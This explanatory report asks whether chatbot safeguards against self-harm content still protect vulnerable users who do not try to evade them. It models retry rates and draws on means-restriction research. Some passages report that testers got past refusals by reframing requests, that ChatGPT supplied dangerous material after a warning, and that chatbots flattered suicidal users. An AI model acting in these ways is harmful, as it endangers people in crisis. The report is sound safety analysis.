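# Chatbot safeguards as friction: do imperfect protections help vulnerable users who do not try to evade them?

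## The claim that imperfect safeguards still protect people

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have safeguards meant to prevent harmful answers, for instance to someone who asks about ways to hurt themselves. Researchers and journalists often test these safeguards by trying to defeat them, and they often succeed. Some people conclude that a safeguard is worthless if changing a few words defeats it. Others argue that most people in distress never reword their questions to get around a safeguard, so one that a tester can defeat in a minute may still protect many of the people who most need it.

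Anyone in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom, or find a local service elsewhere through the online directory Find a Helpline.

Imran Ahmed, who heads the watchdog group Center for Countering Digital Hate, expressed the first view in August 2025, when he called ChatGPT's guardrails "completely ineffective" and "if anything, a fig leaf" in an Associated Press story that PBS carried. The group's researchers had posed as vulnerable teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT. When they repeated their questions on a large scale, they classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had built for teenagers, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls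 ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Cansu Canca and Annika Marie Schoene of Northeastern University tested whether chatbots would keep refusing requests about self-harm and suicide. Four leading models refused at first but complied once Schoene reframed the request, while a fifth, Pi, kept refusing. In Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* (2025), Canca asked "can you really call it a safeguard" when two turns of conversation undo it. But Canca also said that "there is merit in delaying the information", because self-harm and suicide can be impulsive.

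Schoene had to rework the request, so that test doesn't show what happens to a person who asks once and stops. In the typical exchange from the watchdog's test, ChatGPT gave a warning and then supplied the dangerous material anyway. This second finding is more damaging to the case for imperfect safeguards, because a warning followed by the harmful answer doesn't withhold anything from any user.

### Barriers, friction and the people who meet them

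A safeguard is any measure that makes a chatbot withhold, delay or redirect a harmful response. A barrier is a safeguard meant to stop everyone, including people who work to get past it. A bank vault is a barrier, so one successful burglary shows that it failed. Friction is added effort, delay or interruption that people can overcome, though some won't. A shop adds friction when it keeps its cigarettes behind the counter. Any adult can ask for a packet, but some who would have taken one from an open shelf don't ask. The counter is useful for that reason, even though a determined smoker still gets cigarettes.

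A refusal that fails as a barrier can still work as friction. Which standard applies depends on the harm. If one person could use an answer to kill thousands, a single failure is a catastrophe, so the safeguard should be judged as a barrier. When people in distress ask on their own behalf, the harm falls on one person at a time, so a safeguard that stops some of them does some good even if it lets others through.

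A non-adversarial user asks for what they want in their own words and does not try to defeat a safeguard. An example is someone who asks a chatbot whether they can drive home after three drinks, dislikes the answer and ends the conversation. A vulnerable user is someone whom a harmful response is unusually likely to hurt, such as a person in crisis or a minor. For example, ordinary dieting tips that do most adults little harm can do considerable harm to a teenager recovering from an eating disorder.

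Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much a user's vulnerability changes the safety of an answer. They asked professionals in health care and finance to invent users of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable users had several risks that compound one another, such as chronic illness, isolation and debt. A language model then rated three chatbots' replies to questions about health and money from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, it rated the replies about 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same replies about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding some of the user's circumstances to the question did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

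A vulnerable person may still try to get round a chatbot's safeguards, so users who persist are not necessarily hostile. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got round a chatbot's safeguards while having active suicidal thoughts.

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors dating from years before he used it, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family disputes this account and blames OpenAI for releasing a model despite concerns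 about its flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. These are claims by opposing parties in a lawsuit and do not establish what happened. But if OpenAI's account is right, friction did not stop a vulnerable user, which is a difficulty for those who defend it.

A distressed person may also get past a safeguard without trying to. If they repeat a question or keep talking for hours, the chatbot may give an answer that it withheld at first.

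### What the safeguards are

Companies build several kinds of safeguards into chatbots, and they act at different points. The first is the trained refusal, where developers train the model so that it tends to decline certain requests. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI also trains its models to refuse only in part, by giving an incomplete or general answer where the detail could be unsafe.

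A classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks a conversation for signs of risk as it happens. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that break its rules, with stricter settings for minors. On Claude.ai, a detection triggers a banner that points the user to human support, as Anthropic explains. Classifiers miss things, and OpenAI has acknowledged cases in which one underestimated the severity of content and let through material it should have blocked. In May 2026, the company added "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one chat into later ones for a limited time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). They address cases in which a user makes a worrying remark in one chat and a related request that looks harmless by itself in the next.

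A crisis referral is a recommendation to contact a helpline, a clinician or another person. It may appear in the chatbot's reply or in a banner. In Claude, it can include a digital safety plan, which Anthropic's help pages describe as a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. Companies disagree about what else the chatbot should do. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies in February 2026, Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if it judged the risk of self-harm highly probable, whereas ChatGPT kept talking and might offer a calming exercise. They found no stated policy on the subject for DeepSeek's chatbot.

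Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The estimate can catch children who enter a false birth date. It can also be wrong, and a teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult settings without trying to.

The last kind of safeguard involves another person. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive notifications in certain high-risk situations, including signs of potential self-harm (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how adults can nominate a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify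 the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message without any transcript.

Alerts of this sort reach only people who set them up beforehand, and they don't always arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report of such failures. Still, a refusal stops protecting a teenager who won't accept it, while a parent who has received an alert has been warned whatever the teenager types next.

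### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million (ABC7 News, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*), which would mean about 1.2 million people a week have such conversations.

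No newer percentage seems to have replaced the 0.15%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users for February 2026 but no new share, and Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) still cite the 0.15% in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. Applying the old share to the new user count gives 1.35 million, but that assumes the share stayed the same as the user base grew.

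OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can distort the count. Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 users show these signs, and that the detection system wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. That adds about ten false alarms to the fifteen true cases. The estimate may also be too low, because the 0.15% covers explicit signs and leaves out people who only hint. The 1.2 million figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is enough to establish that a safeguard that helps even a small fraction of these people would help many people.

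### What has to be true

An imperfect safeguard can prevent harm by withholding something only if it activates, the user does not keep trying, and the user does not find the same thing elsewhere. Each condition can be met for some people and not for others, so the claim is about how often all three are met at once.

A safeguard has to activate to protect anyone, a condition that public argument tends to skip. The block rate for ordinary users, meaning the share of their harmful requests that a safeguard stops at the first attempt, is missing from the published figures. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, which matches a new model's 91% score on OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent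 average traffic. For real traffic, it estimates that replies that break its rules fell by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting level.

This condition may not always hold. OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. Peart and colleagues tested six models with a simulated user who let signs of distress slip out gradually during everyday tasks. Four of the models met the standards of experienced support workers in only 3–6% of conversations, while the other two, both versions of Claude, did so in 59–87%. The test measured whether a chatbot detects distress and responds to it, not whether it refuses a plainly harmful request. Still, a user who never states the danger outright may get no friction at all.

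The second condition depends on the retry rate, the chance that a user tries again after being refused. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of people writing stories with chatbots, found that 17% of sensitive prompts sent after a refusal repeated the earlier request almost word for word, compared with 8% of those sent after other replies. The 17% is only a rough indication of the retry rate, because it doesn't count reworded requests as repeats and the total leaves out people who gave up and sent no further prompt. The behavior of people writing stories is also weak evidence of how people in crisis would respond to a refusal.

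The third condition concerns substitution, which means turning to another method, place or source when the first is restricted. Canca and Schoene accept that everything the chatbots told them is available elsewhere, and because companies handle the same request so differently, a rival chatbot may provide it. This seems to defeat the claim only if people look elsewhere while the impulse lasts. Suicide researchers have studied the same question for physical methods and have often found that, contrary to what people assumed, not everyone denied one method finds another. People who leave the chatbot for a search engine may also meet more friction there, because, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, search engines have shown crisis numbers in response to such queries for more than a decade.

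## How a safeguard that can be evaded still reduces harm

A small mathematical model, made for this report and not taken from a study, illustrates how much protection is left when anyone who keeps trying can get past a safeguard. Some of its inputs are guesses, so the exact results matter less than how they change when an input changes.

### The share of users who get the harmful response

Suppose each user in a group asks a chatbot, in their own words, for something that would hurt them. Let b be the share of these requests that the safeguard blocks, r the share of blocked users who try again, and s the chance that a retry succeeds. These three numbers determine A, the share of users who end up with the harmful response.

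After the first attempt, a share 1 − b of the users have the response and a share b have met a refusal. Let P be the chance that someone who has met a refusal gets the response in the end. That person first has to try again, which happens with probability r. The retry succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the person is back where they stood after the first refusal, and their chance of getting the response in the end is P once more. So

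P = r × (s + (1 − s) × P)

Collecting the terms in P gives P = rs / (1 − r(1 − s)). Adding the people who got the response at once gives

A = (1 − b) + b × rs / (1 − r(1 − s))

A block rate of 0.9 is a convenient starting value. On difficult conversations about intent to self-harm, OpenAI scored the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at 0.874 and the October version at 0.933. Plain requests may be easier to catch. When Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 single harmful messages from 16 policy areas, 94.67% of the replies were harmless, rising to 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic adds on Claude.ai. Neither test used a cross-section of real users. The values r = 0.17 and s = 0.36 come from the story writers in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, who are a rough stand-in for people in crisis.

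With these values, 100 of every 1,000 users get the response immediately and 900 are refused. Of those 900, 153 try again and 55 succeed. About 17 of the 98 who fail try once more, and 6 succeed. Later attempts add less than one more user. About 162 users get the response in total, so A is about 0.16, and the safeguard has kept the response from the other 838.

Raise r to 0.8, with everything else unchanged, and A climbs to about 0.63. At r = 1 it is exactly 1.

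The value of s is uncertain. Among story writers who retried in both a new conversation and the old one, 28% succeeded in the new one and 7% in the old one. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with adolescents, found that failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse became 10 to 12 percentage points more common when the teenager pushed back on an answer. Chance also matters, because a chatbot can refuse a prompt once and answer the identical prompt the next time. For prompts that had drawn a harmful answer at least once, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimated that the median number of tries needed was two.

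When few people retry, though, s has less effect on A. At r = 0.17, raising s from 0.07 to 1 raises A only from 0.11 to 0.25, because 83% of the people who meet a refusal don't retry. At r = 0.8, the same change in s raises A from 0.30 to 0.82. The argument for friction therefore depends far more on how many people retry than on how easily a retry succeeds.

### Why persistent attackers say little about everyone else

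A person who tests a safeguard by trying to defeat it has a retry rate near 1. When r = 1, the fraction in the formula becomes s/s, so A is 1 whatever the block rate, as long as s is above zero. A safeguard that stops 99% of first requests therefore gets the same result as one that stops 10%, and the tester learns only that s is above zero.

Real tests limit the number of attempts, but the problem remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker adapts to the chatbot's answers. The chatbot passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. If someone kept trying for all ten attempts, the safeguard in the example would hold with probability 0.9 × 0.64⁹, or about 1.6%. Yet it keeps the response from 84% of users who retry at the story writers' rate. A skilled attacker would also have a higher s, which would widen the gap.

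A safeguard meant as a barrier should be judged by how attackers fare against it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models this with a hypothetical developer who wants to stop novices from causing large-scale harm. Experts estimate how much time novices would spend on an attempt and how their chance of success grows with time. Hired testers then measure how many hours the safeguards add. Those hours use up some of the time novices are willing to spend, so fewer attempts succeed.

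Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the argument is difficult to make where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. This is a problem for friction in a crisis, where one answer may be enough. A plot that takes weeks can fail because of added hours, but sending a question again takes seconds. A refusal can therefore protect a person in distress only if that person does not send the question again.

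Vaccine research has a closer parallel. A "leaky" vaccine lowers the chance of infection at each exposure, whereas an "all-or-none" vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, gives the example of a leaky vaccine that halves the risk at each exposure. It protects about half of the people who are exposed once and about 0.2% of those who are exposed nine times. Judging a safeguard by a test with persistent attackers is like judging that vaccine only by the people exposed nine times, which would miss its benefit to people exposed once.

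Even users who do not persist can be exposed repeatedly if they have more than one crisis. If A is 0.16 on each occasion and the occasions are independent, about half of users will have received the harmful response at least once after four crises. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* describes the same loss of protection. Leaky and all-or-none vaccines of equal efficacy are equally protective at first, but vaccinated people may be exposed again and again if the epidemic continues. A person's lifetime risk could therefore be much higher than the 0.16 for a single episode.

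### Users who find the material elsewhere

Some people who give up on the chatbot will find the same material on a website or through a rival chatbot. Let q be their share. Then the total share of users who get the material somewhere is

A + (1 − A) × q

With q = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the total in the main example rises from 0.16 to about 0.41.

| Retry rate | Get it from the chatbot | Get it there or elsewhere (q = 0.3) |
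|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The share of users who never get the material is easier to interpret when written as a product:

b × (1 − r) / (1 − r(1 − s)) × (1 − q)

In the main example, the safeguard protects about 59% of users (0.9 × 0.93 × 0.7). The factors are, in order, the chance that the safeguard activates, the chance that a user it has stopped doesn't get through later, and the chance that a user who gives up doesn't find the material elsewhere. Because they are multiplied, one low factor makes the whole result low. If q, the chance of finding the material elsewhere, were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the safeguard would protect about 8% of users, and only 9% even if nobody retried.

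### Stopping users and removing risk

So far every user has counted equally. But some people are much more likely than others to be harmed if they get the response, and they may also be more likely to keep trying.

Retry rates almost certainly differ between groups. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which a chatbot happened to refuse a prompt with conversations in which it happened to answer a nearly identical one. For one version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 7.6 percentage points in one sample of traffic and by 2.9 points in another. Writing again is not the same as retrying, but the difference between the samples suggests that retry rates vary too.

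Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users always persist and the other 900 retry at the rate of 0.17. The safeguard stops none of the 100 and about 754 of the 900, or about 75% of all users. Suppose also that the persistent users account for half of the harm that would occur if everyone got the response. The safeguard prevents none of that half and 84% of the other half, which is about 42% of the total harm. With substitution at q = 0.3, the figure falls to about 29%.

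More generally, if the persistent tenth of users accounts for a share w of the risk, the safeguard removes 0.84 × (1 − w) of the total risk. If persistent users are no more at risk than anyone else, w is one tenth and the safeguard removes about 75% of the risk. If w is nine tenths, it removes about 8%. The safeguard stops about 75% of users in both cases, so a company could truthfully publish that figure in either.

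Public health research offers a reason to think w may not be so large. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* illustrates this with alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the disease burden though each heavy drinker faces a higher risk. In the mathematical model in *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics*, slightly reducing risk across a large population did more than reducing it among people with mental illness. That result holds in practice only if reducing risk is at least as feasible in the larger group.

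Rose's argument supports refusals because they reach many people with little burden. But the argument is about how many people are at low risk, not how risk divides between chatbot users who persist and those who give up, which nobody seems to have measured. Everyone in this example has also already asked for something harmful, so the group is likely to include a smaller share of people at very low risk than the general population does.

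Persistent users are also overrepresented among those who receive the harmful response. In the example, they are 10% of all users but about 41% of this group. Edlefsen shows the same effect with vaccines, where high-risk people make up a larger share of infections in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. Court cases and news stories usually start from someone a safeguard failed to protect, so they will tend to make vulnerable users look more persistent than they are.

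### When the safeguard doesn't recognise distress

A low block rate reduces a safeguard's benefit more than any other factor considered so far, except when nearly all users keep trying after being blocked. A safeguard can't protect a larger share of users than it stops at the first attempt.

If b falls to 0.05 because users only hint at their distress and the chatbot misses the hints, A is about 0.95 at the story writers' retry rate. The safeguard keeps the response from fewer than 5% of users, and with q = 0.3 it protects about 3%. It makes no difference that these users give up easily, because nearly all of them get the response on their first try.

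The value 0.05 is plausible. Most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested rarely responded well to distress that a user revealed gradually, although that test did not measure refusals. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and reported significant gains over earlier models.

The block rate can also differ between people discussing the same topic. A chatbot has more to detect when someone writes plainly about suicide than when they hide it. If people who hide it are at greater risk, an average b of 0.9 will overstate how much the safeguard reduces harm, as an average retry rate does.

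### Harm done by the safeguard

A refusal can itself cause harm. For instance, a person who has just confided in a chatbot may feel rejected by a stock reply and stop looking for help. The model should include a term for this harm.

Let M be the share of users whom the safeguard protects, 0.59 in the main example, and let D be the average harm that the response would have done to each of them. Let k be the average harm that the safeguard does to a person it stops. It stops a share b of the users in the group, and it also stops some people by mistake, such as a nurse with a professional question. Call the number of mistakes f for each user in the group. The net benefit per user is then

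M × D − k × (b + f)

The safeguard does more good than harm as long as k/D is smaller than M / (b + f).

If the safeguard wrongly stops one in 1,000 users outside the group, as in the earlier example, it makes about 10 mistakes for every 15 users in the group, so f is about 0.67. The safeguard is then worthwhile unless stopping a person does, on average, more than 37% as much harm as the response would have done. If it wrongly stops one in 100, it makes about 100 mistakes for the same 15 users, and the limit falls to about 8%.

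The limit is so sensitive because conversations that raise such serious concerns are, according to OpenAI, extremely rare, so mistakes can outnumber the cases the safeguard exists to catch. Rose saw the same drawback in measures aimed at whole populations. *Combating Disease Mongering*, an essay on the marketing of illness, recalls his warning that each person has only a small chance of benefiting, while everyone is exposed to the side effects.

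A low block rate is also a problem here. With a block rate b of 0.05 and one mistaken stop per 1,000 users, the limit is about 5%. A safeguard that misses most people in distress and annoys or shames others could easily do more harm than good.

### What the model leaves out

The model classifies every reply as either harmful or harmless, but many replies fall in between. Anthropic examined why Claude Fable 5.1 scored below earlier models and found cases where the chatbot refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Whether such a reply counts toward b depends on how strict the grader is. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative.

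The model also leaves out time. A user who gets the response on a second attempt the next morning counts the same as one who got it at once, although an impulse may have passed in between. The model also leaves out anything useful that the chatbot offers along with a refusal, such as a crisis referral. Both omissions mean it may understate a safeguard's benefit.

The largest omission has the opposite effect. The model covers only requests that a chatbot can refuse, but some harm builds up over a conversation without any such request. A user might say every evening that their friends would be better off without them, and the chatbot might gently agree that the friends sound uncaring. None of its replies contain dangerous information. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, training on human feedback favors agreeable responses, which can give false validation to someone who is thinking about suicide.

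*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) counted harm across whole conversations about suicidal crises, using a language model to grade chatbots against expert-reviewed criteria. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 red flags per trial, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. The researchers describe the harm from companion apps as structural and found it regardless of the stage of the crisis. Counting how users respond to refusals would miss this kind of harm, because a user can receive a dozen damaging replies without ever being refused or having a reason to retry.

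## What happened when suicide methods were made harder to reach

Means restriction aims to prevent suicide by making a method harder to reach. Authorities have put fences on bridges, banned pesticides and limited how much of a painkiller a shop may sell at once, and researchers have compared deaths before and after. These studies are the closest thing to a test of whether obstacles protect people in a crisis. Some of the measures removed a method almost completely, while others were easy to get around. A chatbot safeguard that fails when someone asks again resembles the measures that were easy to get around, so the case for friction depends on how well those worked.

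### What the reviews found

In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 existing reviews, which covered 179 separate studies from 32 countries. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

Reviews received that rating for having at least two critical weaknesses, usually that the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance and had not explained why they excluded particular studies. Both make it harder to rule out that reviewers picked the studies that suited them. But the rating is less serious than it sounds, because several of the reviews date from before such registration was common. It is also little guide to the quality of the 179 studies themselves, which Steeg and colleagues did not grade. Most of those studies are observational, comparing deaths before and after a change that was not randomly assigned.

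A more serious problem is that the reviews overlap. Ten of them covered measures to prevent jumping, but they drew on only 22 studies, and the average study appears in about four of the ten. Any agreement among these reviews is therefore based largely on evidence from the same few places.

Four reviews pooled results for structural barriers such as fences and nets. The one with the highest quality rating, by Okolie and colleagues, combined 12 studies and found an incidence rate ratio of 0.09, meaning there were about nine deaths after the barriers were installed for every 100 over the same length of time before. The 95% confidence interval was 0.03 to 0.27, or a fall in the death rate of between 73% and 97%. The other three reviews found ratios of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.24.

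Authorities tend to build barriers after an especially bad few years, so some of the decline in suicides might have happened anyway. That could make a modest effect look large, but it is unlikely to account for a decline of nine tenths. The results also varied far more between sites than chance would explain, so 0.09 is a poor forecast for any particular bridge.

The main limitation of this evidence for the friction claim is the type of barrier studied. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the existing evidence comes mostly from high barriers that cover a whole site. The pooled ratios therefore mainly reflect the effect of strong barriers.

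### Gas, pesticides and the Golden Gate Bridge

In the early 1960s, domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales, according to a report by the medical officer of health for Kensington & Chelsea Borough. Over the following decade, Britain's domestic gas became much less poisonous. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by gas fell markedly in every age and sex group between 1960 and 1971 as the gas changed. Kreitman also considered whether a new system for classifying deaths might have distorted the figures. Gas deaths in England and Wales fell by 80–87% between 1963 and 1971, according to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007).

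The total suicide rate fell too, at a time when it might have been expected to rise. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, noted that unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, which in earlier decades had gone with more suicides. Suicides by methods other than gas did keep following unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980. Two series that both drift upward can correlate for unrelated reasons, so this is only supporting evidence. Still, it counts against the idea that Britain simply became a less suicidal country in those years. (In eight of the 13 countries with data on such a change, suicides by other methods rose afterwards, a problem that the next section takes up.)

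Sri Lanka's total suicide rate halved over a ten-year period that coincided with bans on a small number of highly hazardous pesticides. Buckley and Gunnell cited this from then-unpublished data, and the timing alone doesn't rule out other causes. Later research on pesticide bans in several countries makes it more credible that the bans explain the fall. In the better studies that Steeg and colleagues describe, some of which allowed for trends already under way, pesticide suicides fell by 28–61% and suicides by all methods fell by 7–45%.

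Neither case tests friction. A household on the new gas supply had no way to get the old gas back, so retrying could not succeed. In terms of the model in the previous section, it therefore made no difference how often people would have retried. Buckley and Gunnell also observe that the largest historical falls in suicide happened because a smaller share of attempts were fatal, and that the number of attempts did not necessarily fall. Friction is supposed to work differently, by making people give up.

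Pesticide rules offer one comparison between strong and weak measures. A review that Steeg and colleagues rated moderate to high in quality concluded that bans worked better than licensing requirements. Another review covered only measures that reduced access to pesticides without banning them. Only one of its five studies was large enough to detect an effect, and that study found no evidence that self-poisoning with pesticides had fallen.

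The net at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco is closer to a chatbot safeguard, because people can get past it. It has run the full length of the bridge since January 2024. The counts below come from the Golden Gate Bridge, Highway and Transportation District's *Suicide Deterrent Net* and, for 2025, from Branch's New York Times report *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore*.

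| Period | Suicides | People whom staff stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year before the net | 30 | up to 200 |
| 2024 | 8 | 132 |
| 2025 | 4 | 94 |

Deaths in 2025 were 87% below the earlier average, and none occurred between June and December. The net has not ended suicides at the bridge. Branch reports one death early in 2026, and *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a rescue that November. The bridge's general manager told Branch that officials had been "candid up front that nothing's 100%".

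The table also shows that the number of people whom staff stopped fell by about half, while deaths fell by much more. This suggests that the net deterred some people from coming to the bridge to die, and that a smaller share of those who still came died there. A chatbot could deter users in this way only if they already expected it to refuse.

Counts at one bridge can't show how many lives the net saved overall. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2022, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025), so a reduction of 26 deaths a year would not be noticeable in national figures. In *Forecasting the impact of means restriction on the suicide mortality rate*, Lange, Kim and colleagues (2024) likewise accept that barriers prevent deaths at particular sites but consider them unlikely to meaningfully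 change a country's suicide rate.

### Barriers that leave a way past

Shin and colleagues looked for bridges where authorities had responded to suicides with a measure that people could still get past. They found four with usable records and withheld the bridges' names to avoid encouraging imitation.

Deaths fell at two of the bridges. After a South Korean city added a fence with sensors that alert a rescue team, deaths at the bridge fell from 25.5 a year to 9.5, a rate ratio of 0.37. At a Canadian bridge with fences at selected points, the rate ratio was 0.26, but this estimate is rough (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.76) because the bridge had averaged fewer than two deaths a year.

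Deaths did not fall at two bridges in the United States. One of them had partial fencing for only 14 months before a complete fence replaced it. The rate ratio for those months was 1.49, with an interval from 0.56 to 3.98, so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large increase in deaths. The complete fence had a ratio of 0.89 compared with the years before any fencing, with an interval from 0.37 to 2.12. Shin and colleagues describe this fence's result as much more positive, but the bridge had too few deaths to show whether either fence worked. Purtle and colleagues warn that this problem is common in suicide research, where studies can easily miss a real effect because suicide is rare.

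The failure at the other American bridge is more informative. The authorities put low spikes along its edge as a temporary deterrent, and deaths averaged 9.9 a year before and 12.5 a year after. Austin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention*, studied what appears to be the same bridge, so the two papers amount to one case. They counted survivors as well as deaths, 227 people in the 22 years before the spikes and 71 in about six years after. They found no difference in trend between jumps from the bridge and jumps from other places in the county. Witnesses reported that people got past the spikes easily or ignored them.

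Even the spikes may have helped a little. When Shin and colleagues started the comparison in 2010 instead of 1997, the ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.11. But neither paper gives evidence that the spikes helped much.

Some partial barriers may have worked because they also brought other people in. This may have happened at both of the bridges where deaths fell. The South Korean fence alerts rescuers. On the Canadian bridge, Shin and colleagues suggest, the fences may have made a person in distress more noticeable to drivers and given drivers more chance to intervene. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, from two bridges. *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge* describes another South Korean bridge, which at first had no strong obstacle. A system for spotting unusual behavior there led to more interventions, but the change in deaths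 was not statistically significant. After the authorities added a barrier, deaths fell by 74%. If obstacles and rescuers do work best together, the nearest chatbot equivalent is a refusal combined with an alert to a parent or trusted contact.

Evidence from a bridge in New Zealand is more favorable to imperfect barriers. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* reports that suicides there increased fivefold after a medium-height barrier was removed. This is more persuasive than another decrease after a barrier was installed, because neither a general decline in suicide nor a return to normal after a few bad years would cause an increase.

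More complete measures nevertheless worked better than less complete ones where researchers could compare the two. A Swiss study of 15 sites, which Shin and colleagues cite, found that measures covering only part of a site were less effective. Steeg and colleagues also report that full-height barriers on railway platforms worked better than half-height ones. Studies of firearm laws tend to find small effects, and their methods have serious weaknesses. Steeg and colleagues suggest that restricting access could be harder where guns are common, because a household may have several.

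### Limits on packs of painkillers

In September 1998, the United Kingdom limited how much paracetamol (acetaminophen), a common painkiller, shops and pharmacies can sell in one pack without a prescription. The government also agreed voluntary limits on how much a shop would sell in one purchase. Buyers did not have to give a reason or wait. The law only made a large quantity slightly harder to buy, so it is the closest physical counterpart to a chatbot safeguard that a user can get past by trying again.

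As one would expect, some people got around the restriction. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study from three years later, in which 46% of people who came to hospital after an overdose had bought potentially harmful amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the law.

Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, compared the years before and after the law, using national records of suicides, data from six liver units and five general hospitals, and sales figures. They found that admissions to liver units and liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by around 30% in the four years after the law, and that large overdoses fell by 20% in the second and third years. These results match the way the law was meant to work, because overdoses should have become smaller if people were taking them as often as before but had less to hand.

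A longer follow-up found a fall in deaths too. Suicides with paracetamol in England and Wales fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009, according to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and Chitty, 2021). The rate ratio for the law was 0.60, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.77, while the ratio for other methods of suicide was almost unchanged at 0.98. Paracetamol poisoning still killed an average of 121 people a year, and the researchers in the follow-up suggested stronger enforcement and smaller packs (Medical Xpress, 2013).

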